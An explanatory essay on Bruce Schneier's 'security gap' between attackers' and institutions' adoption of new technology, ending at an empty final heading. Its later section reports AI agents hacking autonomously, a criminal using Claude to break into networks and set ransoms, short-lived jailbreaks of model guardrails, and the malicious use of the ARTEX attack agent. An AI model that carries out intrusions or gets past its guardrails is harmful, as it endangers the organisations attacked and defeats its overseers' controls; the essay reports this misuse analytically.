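# Schneier's security gap: why attackers exploit new technology before institutions adapt

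## What the security gap is

The security gap is the delay between attackers' first use of a new technology and society's effective response. The name comes from Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer. He argues that people who break rules can adopt an invention as soon as it helps them, while police forces, companies and governments first have to agree on a response, pay for it and learn how to use it. Until then, rule-breakers can get away with more than before.

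Schneier (2012) illustrates this in *How Changing Technology Affects Security* with a bank robber at the end of the horse-and-buggy era. A robber who gets a motorcar can use it as a getaway car the same day. The town's police department has to decide that it needs a car, find the money, choose a model, buy it, train its officers and write rules for them. Even then, the robber can drive to another town where the police still ride horses. The robber keeps the advantage until many departments have acted, and none of them controls how long the others take.

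### Defectors and societal pressures

The vocabulary behind the idea comes from *Liars and Outliers* (Schneier, 2012), a book from the same year. It starts from a conflict between the interest of a group and the interests of its members. For example, everyone is better off if nobody steals, but any one person might gain by stealing. In Schneier's terms, people "cooperate" when they follow the group's norm and "defect" when they break it for their own ends.

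"Defector" is a morally neutral term. Burglars and tax evaders are defectors, and so were the four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. The label also depends on the group. Members of the Stasi, the East German secret police, followed the norms of their state until the Berlin Wall fell, then became defectors in a united Germany.

Schneier describes four kinds of "societal pressure" that limit defection. Morals work inside a person's head. Reputation works through other people's reactions. Institutions make rules and laws and punish those who break them. Security systems include locks, guards and alarms, as well as audits and forensic work after the event. Chapter 16 of the book, *Technological Advances*, opens with the point that as societies grow, they rely more on institutions and security systems, and the whole arrangement becomes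 more expensive and harder to adapt. This is part of the reason the response is slow, since equipment such as police cars has to go through a procurement process, while disapproval doesn't.

The scope of defection is how much defectors can get away with at a given time. Schneier includes in it the number of defectors, how often they defect and how much damage they do. He wants to keep it at a manageable level rather than reduce it to zero, because he thinks a society with no defection would stagnate. A society can therefore catch up with a new kind of crime without eliminating it.

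### Where the term appears

Schneier has made the argument both with and without the term "security gap". According to the list in Schneier's *Figures*, the last of the book's fifteen diagrams is titled "The Security Gap". *Liars and Outliers Review*, a reader's piece on Schneier's website, counts the gap among the book's most important points and explains it through weapons: bows led defenders to wear armour, and firearms then made the armour useless.

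The bank robber essay came out in the March/April 2012 issue of the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Schneier noted on his blog that he had adapted it from chapter 16, but the essay doesn't use the word "gap". He used the word again that year in his talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012* (2012), he described a "natural security gap" and gave two reasons for it: attackers make the first move, and they have a shorter procurement cycle. He added that police officers "raised on Agatha Christie novels" often had no training in computer crime, which lengthened the delay.

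Schneier defined the security gap in two 2013 texts. *Our New Regimes of Trust* (Schneier, 2013) describes a "time lag" that starts when the bad guys work out how to exploit a new technology and ends when the good guys work out how to restore the balance. *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, a long essay published in *The Atlantic* that October, covers the contest between large institutions and nimble groups such as criminals and dissidents. It describes how online criminals took advantage of internet commerce at once while the police needed a decade to catch up, and how dissidents organised on social media before totalitarian regimes made use of it. Schneier calls this delay a "security gap".

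### Three claims in one essay

The 2012 essay makes three claims without clearly separating them, and only the first describes the security gap itself. The first is that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders, as the bank robber does. The second is that defenders must cover every possible route, while an attacker needs only one. The third is that defence is reactive, with societies mostly introducing a measure after somebody has carried out the kind of attack it should stop.

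Schneier argues that as systems grow more complicated, more attacks become possible, and so defectors have "a first-mover advantage". But having more ways to attack does not let an attacker act sooner. If the police and a robber bought their first cars on the same morning, the police would not be behind, but they would still have to watch every bank in town while the robber picked one. In a town with a single bank, the police would have only one place to guard, but they could still fall behind the robber if the council took three years to approve their car.

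Late reaction is more closely related to the security gap because it can lengthen it. If the police start to think about cars only after the first motorised robbery, they add the time spent waiting to the time spent buying. Even a police chief who foresaw the getaway car would still need a budget for police cars. Reaction can also come late when nobody has adopted a new technology. Schneier gives the example of the airport shoe scanner, which was introduced after someone tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb hidden in a shoe, although neither shoes nor explosives were new.

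Schneier credits the claim about routes to the Prussian general and military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who supposedly called the defender's predicament "the position of the interior". This is a strange use of Clausewitz, who wrote in the chapter *Offence and Defence* of *On War* that "the defensive form of War is in itself stronger than the offensive". In *Excerpts from On War*, he credits the defender with the advantage of terrain, the use of more fortresses and the help of the local population, who bring news of the enemy to every patrol. Even the interior position favours the defender, because a force in the middle keeps its parts close together and can move them over shorter distances than an enemy converging on it from several sides.

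Clausewitz considers something like Schneier's case in the chapter *the relations of the offensive and defensive to each other in strategy*, where a defender is "compelled to distribute his forces upon several points of approach". But he introduces this as a supposition, not as the normal condition of defence. He grants that a strategic surprise often ends a war at a single blow, but he thinks it does little to shift the balance towards the attacker because it depends on some great mistake by the other side.

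Schneier may still be right about computers. Clausewitz's attacker grows weaker with every mile of the march because he has to leave men behind to hold the road, but an intruder on a network doesn't. The claim about routes therefore needs support other than Clausewitz's authority. Schneier later argued more simply, in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, that the attacker chooses the time and method, while the defender must secure against every type of attack. This argument concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. It would hold even if both sides adopted every invention on the same day.

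### Time, damage and the end of the delay

The meaning of "gap" shifts even within the *Atlantic* essay. Schneier introduces it as a delay. Two sentences later he writes that more innovations to exploit will mean "more damage", which he then restates, using "in other words", as an increasing period of time.

Time and damage can move in opposite directions. Take one new technology that the police need ten years to answer, and suppose that in the meantime criminals use it to steal $1 million a year. The damage is $10 million. Now take five technologies that cost victims the same amount each year, and suppose that the police answer each of them in four years. The damage has doubled to $20 million although the delay has fallen by more than half. If *t* is the delay for each technology and *h* the harm it does per year, assumed constant, then

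total damage = *t*₁*h*₁ + *t*₂*h*₂ + *t*₃*h*₃ + …

and the security gap for any one technology is its *t* alone. Keeping the word for the length of time has a practical advantage. Schneier also claims that faster technological change widens the gap, and rising losses from crime would not be enough to prove that.

Later in the essay, Schneier uses the word in yet another sense. He predicts that "there will always be a security gap" in which people with enough technical skill can operate, but a permanent gap is not really a delay. Perhaps he means that each invention opens a new gap before institutions have closed the last one, which would fit the definition.

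The two 2013 definitions also differ on when the delay ends. Under the February definition, it ends when society has restored the balance by any means, while the October definition requires institutions to make better use of the same technologies than the nimble groups do. The February version is better, because a bank that installs a stronger vault may defeat the motorised robber without the police buying cars. Something similar seems to have happened with early online markets for stolen credit cards, such as CardersMarket and DarkMarket, which Schneier cites as evidence of criminals' flexibility. A reader of his blog replied that federal agents had brought these sites down with informants and infiltration, both very old police methods.

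The end of a security gap is not always good. In Schneier's example, Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organise, and the government then used it to find out whom to arrest.

### Fingerprints, radios and internet crime

Schneier concedes that some technologies favour the defender from the start. Fingerprinting let the police identify suspects who had already left the scene, and in his view it gave criminals no advantage. He puts car immobilisers, house alarms and computer authentication in the same group. These are exceptions to the rule that attackers benefit first, but they are consistent with the definition, because the gap has no starting point if attackers have no use for the technology. A police force that took ten years to adopt fingerprinting would have missed some arrests, but criminals would have been no better off than before.

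Readers disputed these examples on the day Schneier posted the essay on his blog. They pointed out that a criminal could plant somebody else's fingerprint, or set off a house alarm to draw the police away from the real target. Most of this was speculation, though one reader linked to a 2010 news story about a hacker who had disabled cars. If the readers are right, a gap can open long after defenders adopt a technology. For fingerprints, it would begin with the first planted print and last until investigators could reliably detect the trick. The delay therefore has to be measured separately for each use of a technology, since one invention may have several uses that begin decades apart.

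Both police and criminals could use radio, but Schneier argues that officers on the street gained more from it than criminals did. This doesn't establish who had radios first, since criminals could have had them two years before the police and still benefited less overall.

Early internet crime is the best example of the security gap, and it shows why attackers adapt quickly. Schneier writes that the Mafia did not move online at once. Instead, new criminals appeared who understood the internet. Cities could not dismiss their old detectives and hire people who understood it. Attackers adapt quickly as a group because newcomers can join without anyone's permission, even though an individual criminal may be as slow to change as any police officer.

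The length of this gap is much less certain. Schneier put it at "the better part of a decade" in 2012 and at a decade in 2013, but these figures are informed impressions rather than measurements, and he doesn't date either end of the gap. In the 2013 essay, the new criminals emerge as soon as commerce comes to the internet. In the 2012 essay, their organised groups form "within a decade or so" of that moment, which could move the start of the gap by years. The end is also unclear, because he wrote in 2013 that cybercrime was still pervasive even though the police had become better at dealing with it.

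### Window of exposure and cultural lag

Schneier (2000) had earlier named a narrower delay, the "window of exposure", in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. A single vulnerability, or software flaw, creates this window, which stays open until the vendor has issued a patch (an update that removes the flaw) and users have installed it. The window requires only a mistake in an existing product, not new technology, and a repair closes it without any change in how society organises its defences.

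In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn described a much broader delay, which he called "cultural lag". He argued that machines and other material conditions change first, and that laws and customs adjust later. His main example was the slow arrival of compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Cultural lag doesn't require an adversary, since factory machinery injured workers without anyone setting out to exploit the old liability laws. The security gap exists only because somebody takes advantage of it. Ogburn admitted that it is often hard to say when a lag begins and ends, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics faulted his concept for its subjectivity. The security gap shares this weakness, because measuring it in years requires fixing the same two dates.

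## Does faster technological change widen the gap?

Schneier thinks the security gap is growing, and that society may eventually be unable to live with it. He made this case twice in 2013. In March, the magazine *Wired* published *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (Schneier, 2013), which he reposted on his blog as *When Technology Overtakes Security* (Schneier, 2013). The *Atlantic* essay followed in October. Together, the two essays contain an argument with five premises:

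1. Most new technologies reach nimble people, such as criminals and dissidents, before they reach institutions.
2. Institutions respond slowly because many people have to act together.
3. When more technologies arrive, and arrive faster, society is more exposed.
4. Technology lets each attacker do more damage, so society can tolerate fewer attackers.
5. A defence that works by catching up will therefore fail at some point.

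In March, Schneier asked whether society could maintain security as technology advanced, and answered, "I don't think it can." By October he was less pessimistic, and thought society would probably avoid both a police state and a collapse, but a stable middle ground would be hard to find.

### Who gets a new technology first

George Orwell argued in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* that whom a weapon helps depends instead on its cost and complexity. Rifles and hand grenades were cheap and simple, so they gave ordinary people a chance against the state. Tanks, battleships and bombers strengthened the governments that could afford them. Despite a rumour that a lone lunatic in a laboratory might soon be able to blow up civilisation, Orwell gathered from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb. When a new technology is too expensive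 for criminals, they can't be the first to adopt it, however nimble they are.

Schneier can reply that his claim is only about most technologies, and that the internet is closer to Orwell's rifle than to his battleship. This is fair, but it limits the claim to technologies that individuals can buy, run and have a use for. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China, where the state was the main party that stood to gain. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest with almost three million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Local governments bought far more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an incident. Like fingerprinting, facial recognition favoured the police from the start.

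### Why institutions are slow

The Chinese purchases are also a problem for the claim that institutions respond slowly, since a municipal police department acquired new technology in about three months, which Schneier's horse-and-buggy police could not do. But the product already existed, and the department didn't have to wait for every other city to agree. Schneier's explanation still holds if delay depends on how many people have to agree rather than on the size of the institution.

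Agreement is only part of the delay, because a defence also takes time to spread. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a British Home Office report, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) traced the spread of the electronic immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without its key. Between 1989 and 1992, immobilisers appeared in all seven countries they studied, but took another eight to fourteen years to reach half the cars on the road. Recorded thefts then fell by roughly 40 per cent over the next five years. In Australia, thefts had kept rising until 2001, probably because thieves could still find plenty of older cars without immobilisers.

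Laws affected how quickly immobilisers spread. European countries required them in new cars from 1998 and reached the halfway point in about 2000. The United States had no such requirement and reached it in about 2006. Hardly anyone fitted an immobiliser to an old car, so even the European countries had to wait for drivers to replace their vehicles. Schneier discusses committees and budgets but not this slow replacement of old equipment.

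Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001/02) argued that defenders could avoid much of the delay by thinking ahead. It described how companies design products such as mobile phones without considering crime, suffer a "crime harvest", and only then add security. Ekblom wanted designers to "think thief" before a product goes on sale.

Foresight doesn't always produce a quick response, though. In January 2016, Morgan and colleagues warned that criminals could already get equipment to defeat immobilisers, and that thefts might rise once casual offenders learned about it. In June 2025, Autocar's *New keyless car theft law 'won't stop the criminals'* reported more than 61,343 vehicle thefts in the previous year, double the 2015 total. Thieves took about 40 per cent of the vehicles without the keys. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* banned electronic devices used in vehicle theft, ten years after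 the warning.

The police chiefs in NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* blame such devices for most recent vehicle thefts, a larger share than Autocar's figure suggests. They expect the ban to help, while the security expert in Autocar's article doubts it will solve the problem. The ban may close this gap, but nobody yet knows whether thefts will fall.

### More gaps or longer gaps

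Faster change can leave society more exposed even if institutions never become slower. If each new exploitable technology opens one gap, then on average

number of open gaps = technologies arriving per year × delay in years.

Suppose society always needs ten years to respond to an exploitable technology. If one arrives every five years, two gaps are open at any time. If one arrives every year, ten are open, so criminals have five times as many opportunities even though society responds to each technology as quickly as before.

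Schneier also makes the stronger claim that the delay itself is getting longer. Infosecurity Magazine reported him saying at Black Hat that a time of the greatest technology also had "the greatest security gap". But more frequent arrivals of new technology would lengthen the delay only if something else were also true, for example if institutions could handle only so many problems at once.

Suppose that one new technology arrives every year, but the police can adapt to only one every two years. After ten years they have adapted to five and have a backlog of five. The next one waits about ten years for its turn, and one that arrives a decade later waits about twenty, so the delay grows. Schneier hints at something like this when he mentions society's inability to keep up with the exploiters of all its innovations, but he doesn't show that new technologies arrive faster than institutions can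 adapt to them.

The evidence for a lengthening delay is thin. The Police Foundation's *Crime prevention must become a central, systematised feature of public policy* (2026) describes police organisations as "falling further behind", but gives no measurements. Society also may not have to deal with new problems one at a time, since carmakers can work on theft while banks work on fraud. Some defences have protected a large share of targets within a short time. Morgan and colleagues mention steering locks in West Germany in the 1960s and, more recently, security on mobile phones. If technologies arrived twice as often but society responded to each in half the time, the number of open gaps would stay the same.

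Quartz's *How to understand "The battle for power on the internet"* (2013) objects that advancing technology has always created a security gap. This is true, but it doesn't show whether today's gaps last longer than past ones. To find out, somebody would have to measure the delay for many technologies over a long period.

### The numbers game

Schneier calls the relation between damage and tolerance "a numbers game". If a society will tolerate total harm *H* in a year and each offender does harm *d*, it can tolerate *H*/*d* offenders. For example, a society that tolerates $100 million of theft a year can tolerate 10,000 thieves who each steal $10,000. If the internet lets each thief steal $100,000, the society can tolerate only 1,000 of them.

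The calculation assumes that *H* stays the same, but there is little reason to think it does. Vehicle crime in England and Wales fell to about a fifth of its mid-1990s level, according to Morgan and colleagues, even though the roads had eight million more vehicles. When thefts rose again from this low base, Parliament passed a new law. People seem to tolerate less crime once they are used to lower levels of it. If tolerable harm halves while the damage per thief rises tenfold, the tolerable number of thieves falls to a twentieth of what it was.

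Tolerance also depends on the kind of harm. Schneier points out that more Americans die in car crashes each month than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet terrorism frightens them more. He thinks society can survive more than people think it can. A society may therefore be able to survive much more harm than it will accept. Schneier's argument depends on how much harm society can survive when he writes about the end of civilisation, and on how much it will accept when he writes about ordinary crime.

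It is fairly clear that technology lets each thief do more harm, since an online criminal doesn't have to visit every victim. It is less clear that technology lets each killer do more harm. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that one person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago. He found no case of a lone killer with a thousand or more victims. The 19 hijackers of 11 September killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000. Kelly argues that powerful weapons need many helpers, and that the more people a plan needs, the more resistance it meets.

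Kelly's atomic figures count everyone who developed the weapon, but later users of a technology don't have to invent it again. Schneier worries about the point when a dangerous technology becomes cheap or, as he puts it, when today's doctoral theses become tomorrow's school science projects. Kelly's record of past killings cannot rule this out. He does consider whether AI could do the work of the helpers a lone villain lacks, and answers that society could use the same AI to stop him.

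In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, Schneier (2017) replied to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had documented a long decline in violence. Pinker's trends describe the average person with the average technology, while Schneier is concerned with the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. He thinks Pinker's trends are linear, while the ones that concern him "seem to be exponential". If so, the ability of a few people to cause destruction could grow faster than everyone else improves. He offers no data for the exponential curve.

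He also argues that as a group grows and becomes easier to destroy, somebody will almost certainly destroy it. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody knows *p*, and the result depends heavily on it. With eight billion people, the chance is about 0.8 per cent a year if *p* is one in a trillion, and more than 99.9 per cent if *p* is one in a billion.

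Hess (2013) replied to the *Wired* essay in *WW*, a post on a mailing list for network operators. He considers the risk of someone ending civilisation astronomically small, because very few people want to do it and almost none of them have the means. He would accept a risk of 0.1 per cent per decade. At a constant rate, this adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a thousand years, and Schneier expects the rate to rise.

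### Whether catching up must fail

Societies mostly punish people who do harm with objects rather than ban the objects. For example, Schneier notes that people may own baseball bats, but the police arrest anyone who uses one in a riot. This works as long as society can tolerate the occasional riot. When society can't tolerate the harm, governments turn to surveillance and bans, which he thinks stop amateurs better than professionals. He concludes that somebody will eventually get through, since no security is perfect.

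But a single failure is only fatal if the harm is enormous. The immobiliser worked well for more than two decades before thieves found ways around it, and car thefts rose as a result. A society can keep catching up with car thieves indefinitely, with some losses each time, but it may have no chance to catch up with somebody who releases a lethal virus made on a home printer. Schneier's conclusion is therefore much stronger for weapons of mass destruction than for the crimes in most of his examples.

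One reader of Schneier's blog found history more encouraging, because societies overwhelmed by mounted raiders and Vikings had responded by forming larger communities with bigger armies and better control over rogue groups. Another reader, replying to a similar suggestion, argued that social control doesn't scale because a large enough population will contain someone immune to shame. Both may be right, since an army can defeat a band of raiders and still be unable to find one determined person.

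Other critics want to change the conditions under which attackers and defenders compete. Patrick (2013), in *WW*, argued that when attacks become cheaper, defenders should make defence cheaper too, with surveillance as the second-best response. The Police Foundation wants to remove opportunities for crime, for example by working with technology companies to make it impossible for children to take nude pictures of themselves. This could spare the police from having to catch up with some crimes. But the police and the companies would first have to agree on what to do, and Schneier expects such coordination to be slow.

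### The quick and the strong

Institutions have an advantage that the bank robber example doesn't show. Schneier argues that technology magnifies the power people already have, so those who start with more also gain more. Suppose a new tool triples everyone's reach. A dissident who could contact 100 people can now contact 300, while a government that could watch 100,000 people can now watch 300,000. The dissident may get the tool years earlier, but the government gains far more from it in the end. Schneier calls this a battle of "quick vs. strong". He adds that the internet also let scattered groups coordinate for the first time.

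Schneier's main example is Syria. On 8 February 2011, the government unblocked Facebook and YouTube, just as protesters across the Arab world were using such sites to organise. *When Social Networks Become Tools of Oppression* (York, 2011) reports that within weeks, detained activists said the authorities had demanded their Facebook passwords. In early May, Syrians who tried to open Facebook received a fake security certificate, and those who ignored the browser's warning gave away their login details. Schneier's blog post *IT for Oppression* (November 2012) cites the fake certificate and calls the dissidents' earlier lead over the government an example of the security gap.

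Later research supports the view that the Syrian state used the internet effectively. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that internet access helps a government learn whom to target. Her 2024 summary in the CPH Tech Policy Brief reports that state violence tended to be highly targeted where Syrians had access, and that killing was more indiscriminate during shutdowns. Surveillance mattered less where the government had informants or soldiers on the ground. The Syrian case fits the idea of a growing gap less well, since the state seems to have adapted in weeks or months rather than a decade.

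The security gap, like Schneier's term "defector", is morally neutral. If the Syrian government had taken longer to adapt, some activists might have stayed out of prison. Closing every gap as fast as possible would therefore be a bad aim, even if it were achievable.

Schneier also warns that fear of the gap can itself do damage. Destabilising technologies frighten people, who then accept more surveillance and stronger institutions. He expects these measures to become more repressive even as skilled people learn to evade them, leaving the burden on everyone else. In China, repression seems to have worked better than he expected. Beraja and colleagues could not measure the effect on unrest directly, but they found that weather that usually favours protest was followed by less protest in places that had invested heavily in facial recognition. Companies that won the contracts went on to produce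 about 49 per cent more software over two years, so the state's demand also helped to develop the technology.

In *The Quick vs the Strong*, a commentary on Cory Doctorow's novel *Walkaway*, Schneier (2017) returned to the contest and judged that trends favoured the strong, because a few companies and governments controlled more and more of the internet. He expected the advantage to shift back and forth, and thought newer technologies could favour the quick again within 20 years. One reader asked whether anyone should always root for the quick, saying he feared their nimbleness as much as the might of the strong. The security gap could still be growing if Schneier is right, because the delay before institutions adapt can lengthen even as fewer people have the skill to exploit it.

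In the *Atlantic* essay, Schneier asks for transparency, and for oversight by courts, legislatures and the press. In the longer term, he wants to reduce differences in power through privacy for individuals, disclosure laws for companies and open government. These proposals would limit what institutions can do with the powers they acquire in the name of security, but they wouldn't help the police adopt new technology sooner.

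The *Wired* essay proposes resilience, or building systems that can survive a devastating attack, as the United States survived when Hurricane Katrina destroyed New Orleans. In the numbers game, resilience raises the amount of harm that society can tolerate. If it doubles that amount, society can live with twice as many offenders, but only until the damage each can do doubles too. Schneier accepts this limit and doubts that resilience can provide more than "additional time".

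## Are attackers adopting AI faster than defenders?

Schneier has applied his argument to AI in two essays. In the first, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote that AI agents, programs that work through a task step by step with little supervision, had begun to break into computers on their own. In June 2025 an agent from the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, where researchers report software flaws, after submitting more than 1,000. In August, seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing. That month, the AI company Anthropic reported stopping a criminal who had used its model Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand.

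Companies used to have some time to install a patch, because turning a published flaw into a working exploit took skill. Adkins and colleagues think companies can no longer count on that delay. An AI agent can cause trouble without being better than the best human hackers, because an average criminal gains a lot from one that is merely faster or can attack more targets at once.

XBOW and the DARPA teams, which were looking for flaws so that somebody could fix them, were using AI at least as early as the extortionist. But a security gap opens when criminals start using a technology, even if others had it first.

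The second essay, Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), is about who the new attackers might be. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, which would have required expertise. Later, "script kiddies" ran tools that other people had written and that they barely understood. Schneier thinks AI extends this ability to far more people. This worries him because they haven't had the long training in which doctors and engineers, who also know how to do great harm, absorb a code of ethics.

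He considers three ways to stop AI models from helping such people, and rejects them all. Companies can build guardrails, which make a model refuse harmful requests, but he expects these to fail in the long term because people will pass around open-weight models that have none. Companies could have their models report malicious requests to the authorities, but he thinks this would gain "a few months at best", for the same reason. They could also remove the dangerous knowledge from their models, but a model needs the same knowledge to find and fix flaws.

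### What criminals said on forums

The best evidence on whether criminals adopted AI quickly comes from their own conversations. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million cybercrime forum posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language instructions. They found 97,895 threads from between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

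They found that criminals were very interested in AI but had little success with it. Nobody gave a credible account of using a language model to find a new vulnerability. Many users asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no guardrails, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. People claiming to have developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". AI coding tools saved time for people who could already program, but beginners couldn't tell which part of the code was broken. Criminals made more use of AI for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which they had already largely automated.

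Hughes and colleagues explain this by pointing out that most cybercrime never depended on programming skill. Criminals buy ready-made scripts or rent whole services, and their difficulties are running the business and getting the money out. If so, people who couldn't program were already able to carry out attacks long before ChatGPT, and an AI that writes code removes an obstacle that few criminals still faced.

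The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Many then complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built. The researchers still found no major disruption of hacking, and advised governments and companies not to panic.

They also found that guardrails worked better than Schneier's essay suggests. After late 2024, forum members struggled to find jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its guardrails, and the ones they found usually worked for a few days or a week. Jailbreaks for open-weight models kept working, but those models were slower and much less useful. This suggests that guardrails had delayed criminals for a year or more, but it doesn't refute Schneier, who was writing about the long term.

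*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in fraud. The study collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, made between February 2018 and January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. It divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds, and counted mentions of AI in each. Of 1,102 mentions, 682 were in the hacking community. Only three were in the execution stage, where fraudsters discuss attacking banks, and five in the extraction stage, where they discuss laundering.

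The small size of these two communities doesn't fully explain the result. If they had mentioned AI as often as the nine communities did overall, there would have been about 19 mentions in execution and 33 in extraction. The first mention in execution came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in extraction after 27 months.

Attackers may use AI without mentioning it, however, since a fraudster who writes emails with ChatGPT has no particular reason to announce it. Sundriyal and colleagues note that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. They can't say whether the lack of mentions means that AI is of little use in these stages, that it has yet to spread there, or that people doing this work don't discuss it on forums.

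### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that lets an AI model plan and run an intrusion. Security testers had designed it for authorised attacks on their clients. The attackers ran it on cheap open-weight models, or on commercial models that they reached through illegal resellers. Schneier had predicted the use of open-weight models, but the use of commercial ones suggests that some criminals still wanted the models with guardrails.

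The agents exploited old weaknesses. They searched more thoroughly than people do, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run, so they could find a forgotten access key in minutes when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They were noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might not be.

ARTEX, the most common of these tools, provides a rare chance to put dates on a security gap. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates its release to July 2026 and the first known malicious use to August at the latest. Attackers therefore needed a few weeks at most to adopt the tool, while the FBI issued its first alert on 13 November, at least ten weeks after they began. The gap was still open then, because an alert isn't an effective response. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but this had little visible effect. Of 8,427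 ARTEX control panels that a scan found exposed on the internet, 7,596 first appeared after the removal, although some of these belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, widened the bureau's warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. It described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, but didn't give the number of attacks. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

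Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that Japanese businesses notified the privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorised access between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September. The daily average rose from about 10 to about 52. The previous fiscal year had 1,256 cases.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI, because the regulator's figures cover all kinds of unauthorised access. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. But a month later, the same outlet's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reported a sharp rise in breaches through contractors. If one contractor holds data for 50 companies, a single break-in could produce 50 reported cases, so the number of attacks may have grown less than the number of cases.

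This change is too recent to appear in either forum study. The Dread data end in January 2026, and the Cambridge data end in July, the month ARTEX came out. Data from open forums would also exclude state-sponsored hackers, whom the FBI lists among ARTEX's users, and gangs that talk only in private.

The autumn attacks do fit Hughes and colleagues' explanation for the earlier calm, which was that the criminal underground rarely invents new technology and mostly adapts mature products from legitimate industry. For more than three years, AI offered criminals little that their existing scripts didn't. Once security testers had built a tool that worked, criminals started using it almost immediately. Attackers can apparently adopt a finished product very quickly even if they weren't early to adopt the technology behind it.

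### Why defenders hesitate

Defenders don't set their own agents to work as quickly as attackers do, although in principle they could if anyone can download these tools. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, attacking agents get a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defending agents often get no such signal because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

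Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacking agent tries 1,000 ways into a company and 999 fail, the attacker has lost almost nothing. But if a defending agent changes 1,000 firewall rules and gets one wrong, it may cut customers off from the company's website, so somebody has to approve each change and answer for it. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a defensive error that does the same, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

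In Schneier's example, police were slow to get cars. Chismon describes a different delay, in which defenders may already have AI but be afraid to use it. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports, and judging other uses partly by how predictable and reversible they are.

The FBI is bolder, advising organisations to let their systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards, because people are too slow to stop an AI-driven attack. The two positions are closer than they look, because this kind of action does well on Chismon's test of reversibility. An employee who is wrongly locked out can get back in within the hour, whereas a faulty change to a hospital's patient records would be hard to undo.

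Many organisations are far from being able to make this choice. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organisations". They depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Their neglect may once have made financial sense, because attackers had better targets. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and brings in only $2,000, so the attack isn't worth making. If an AI agent can do it for $200, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's security hasn't changed.

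One reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, since a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. That may be true of a well-defended bank, but it doesn't apply to a firm that has avoided a breach only because nobody has tried to break in. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar point in November when he blamed the growing danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' exposure to years of "tech on the cheap".

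In October, News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* cited experts who thought slow decision-making inside Japanese organisations was letting the damage spread. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* describes American companies and government agencies as slow to adopt AI agents, with agencies also facing privacy and compliance hurdles. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit Schneier's account of committees and budgets slowing institutions down.

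### Finding flaws and fixing them

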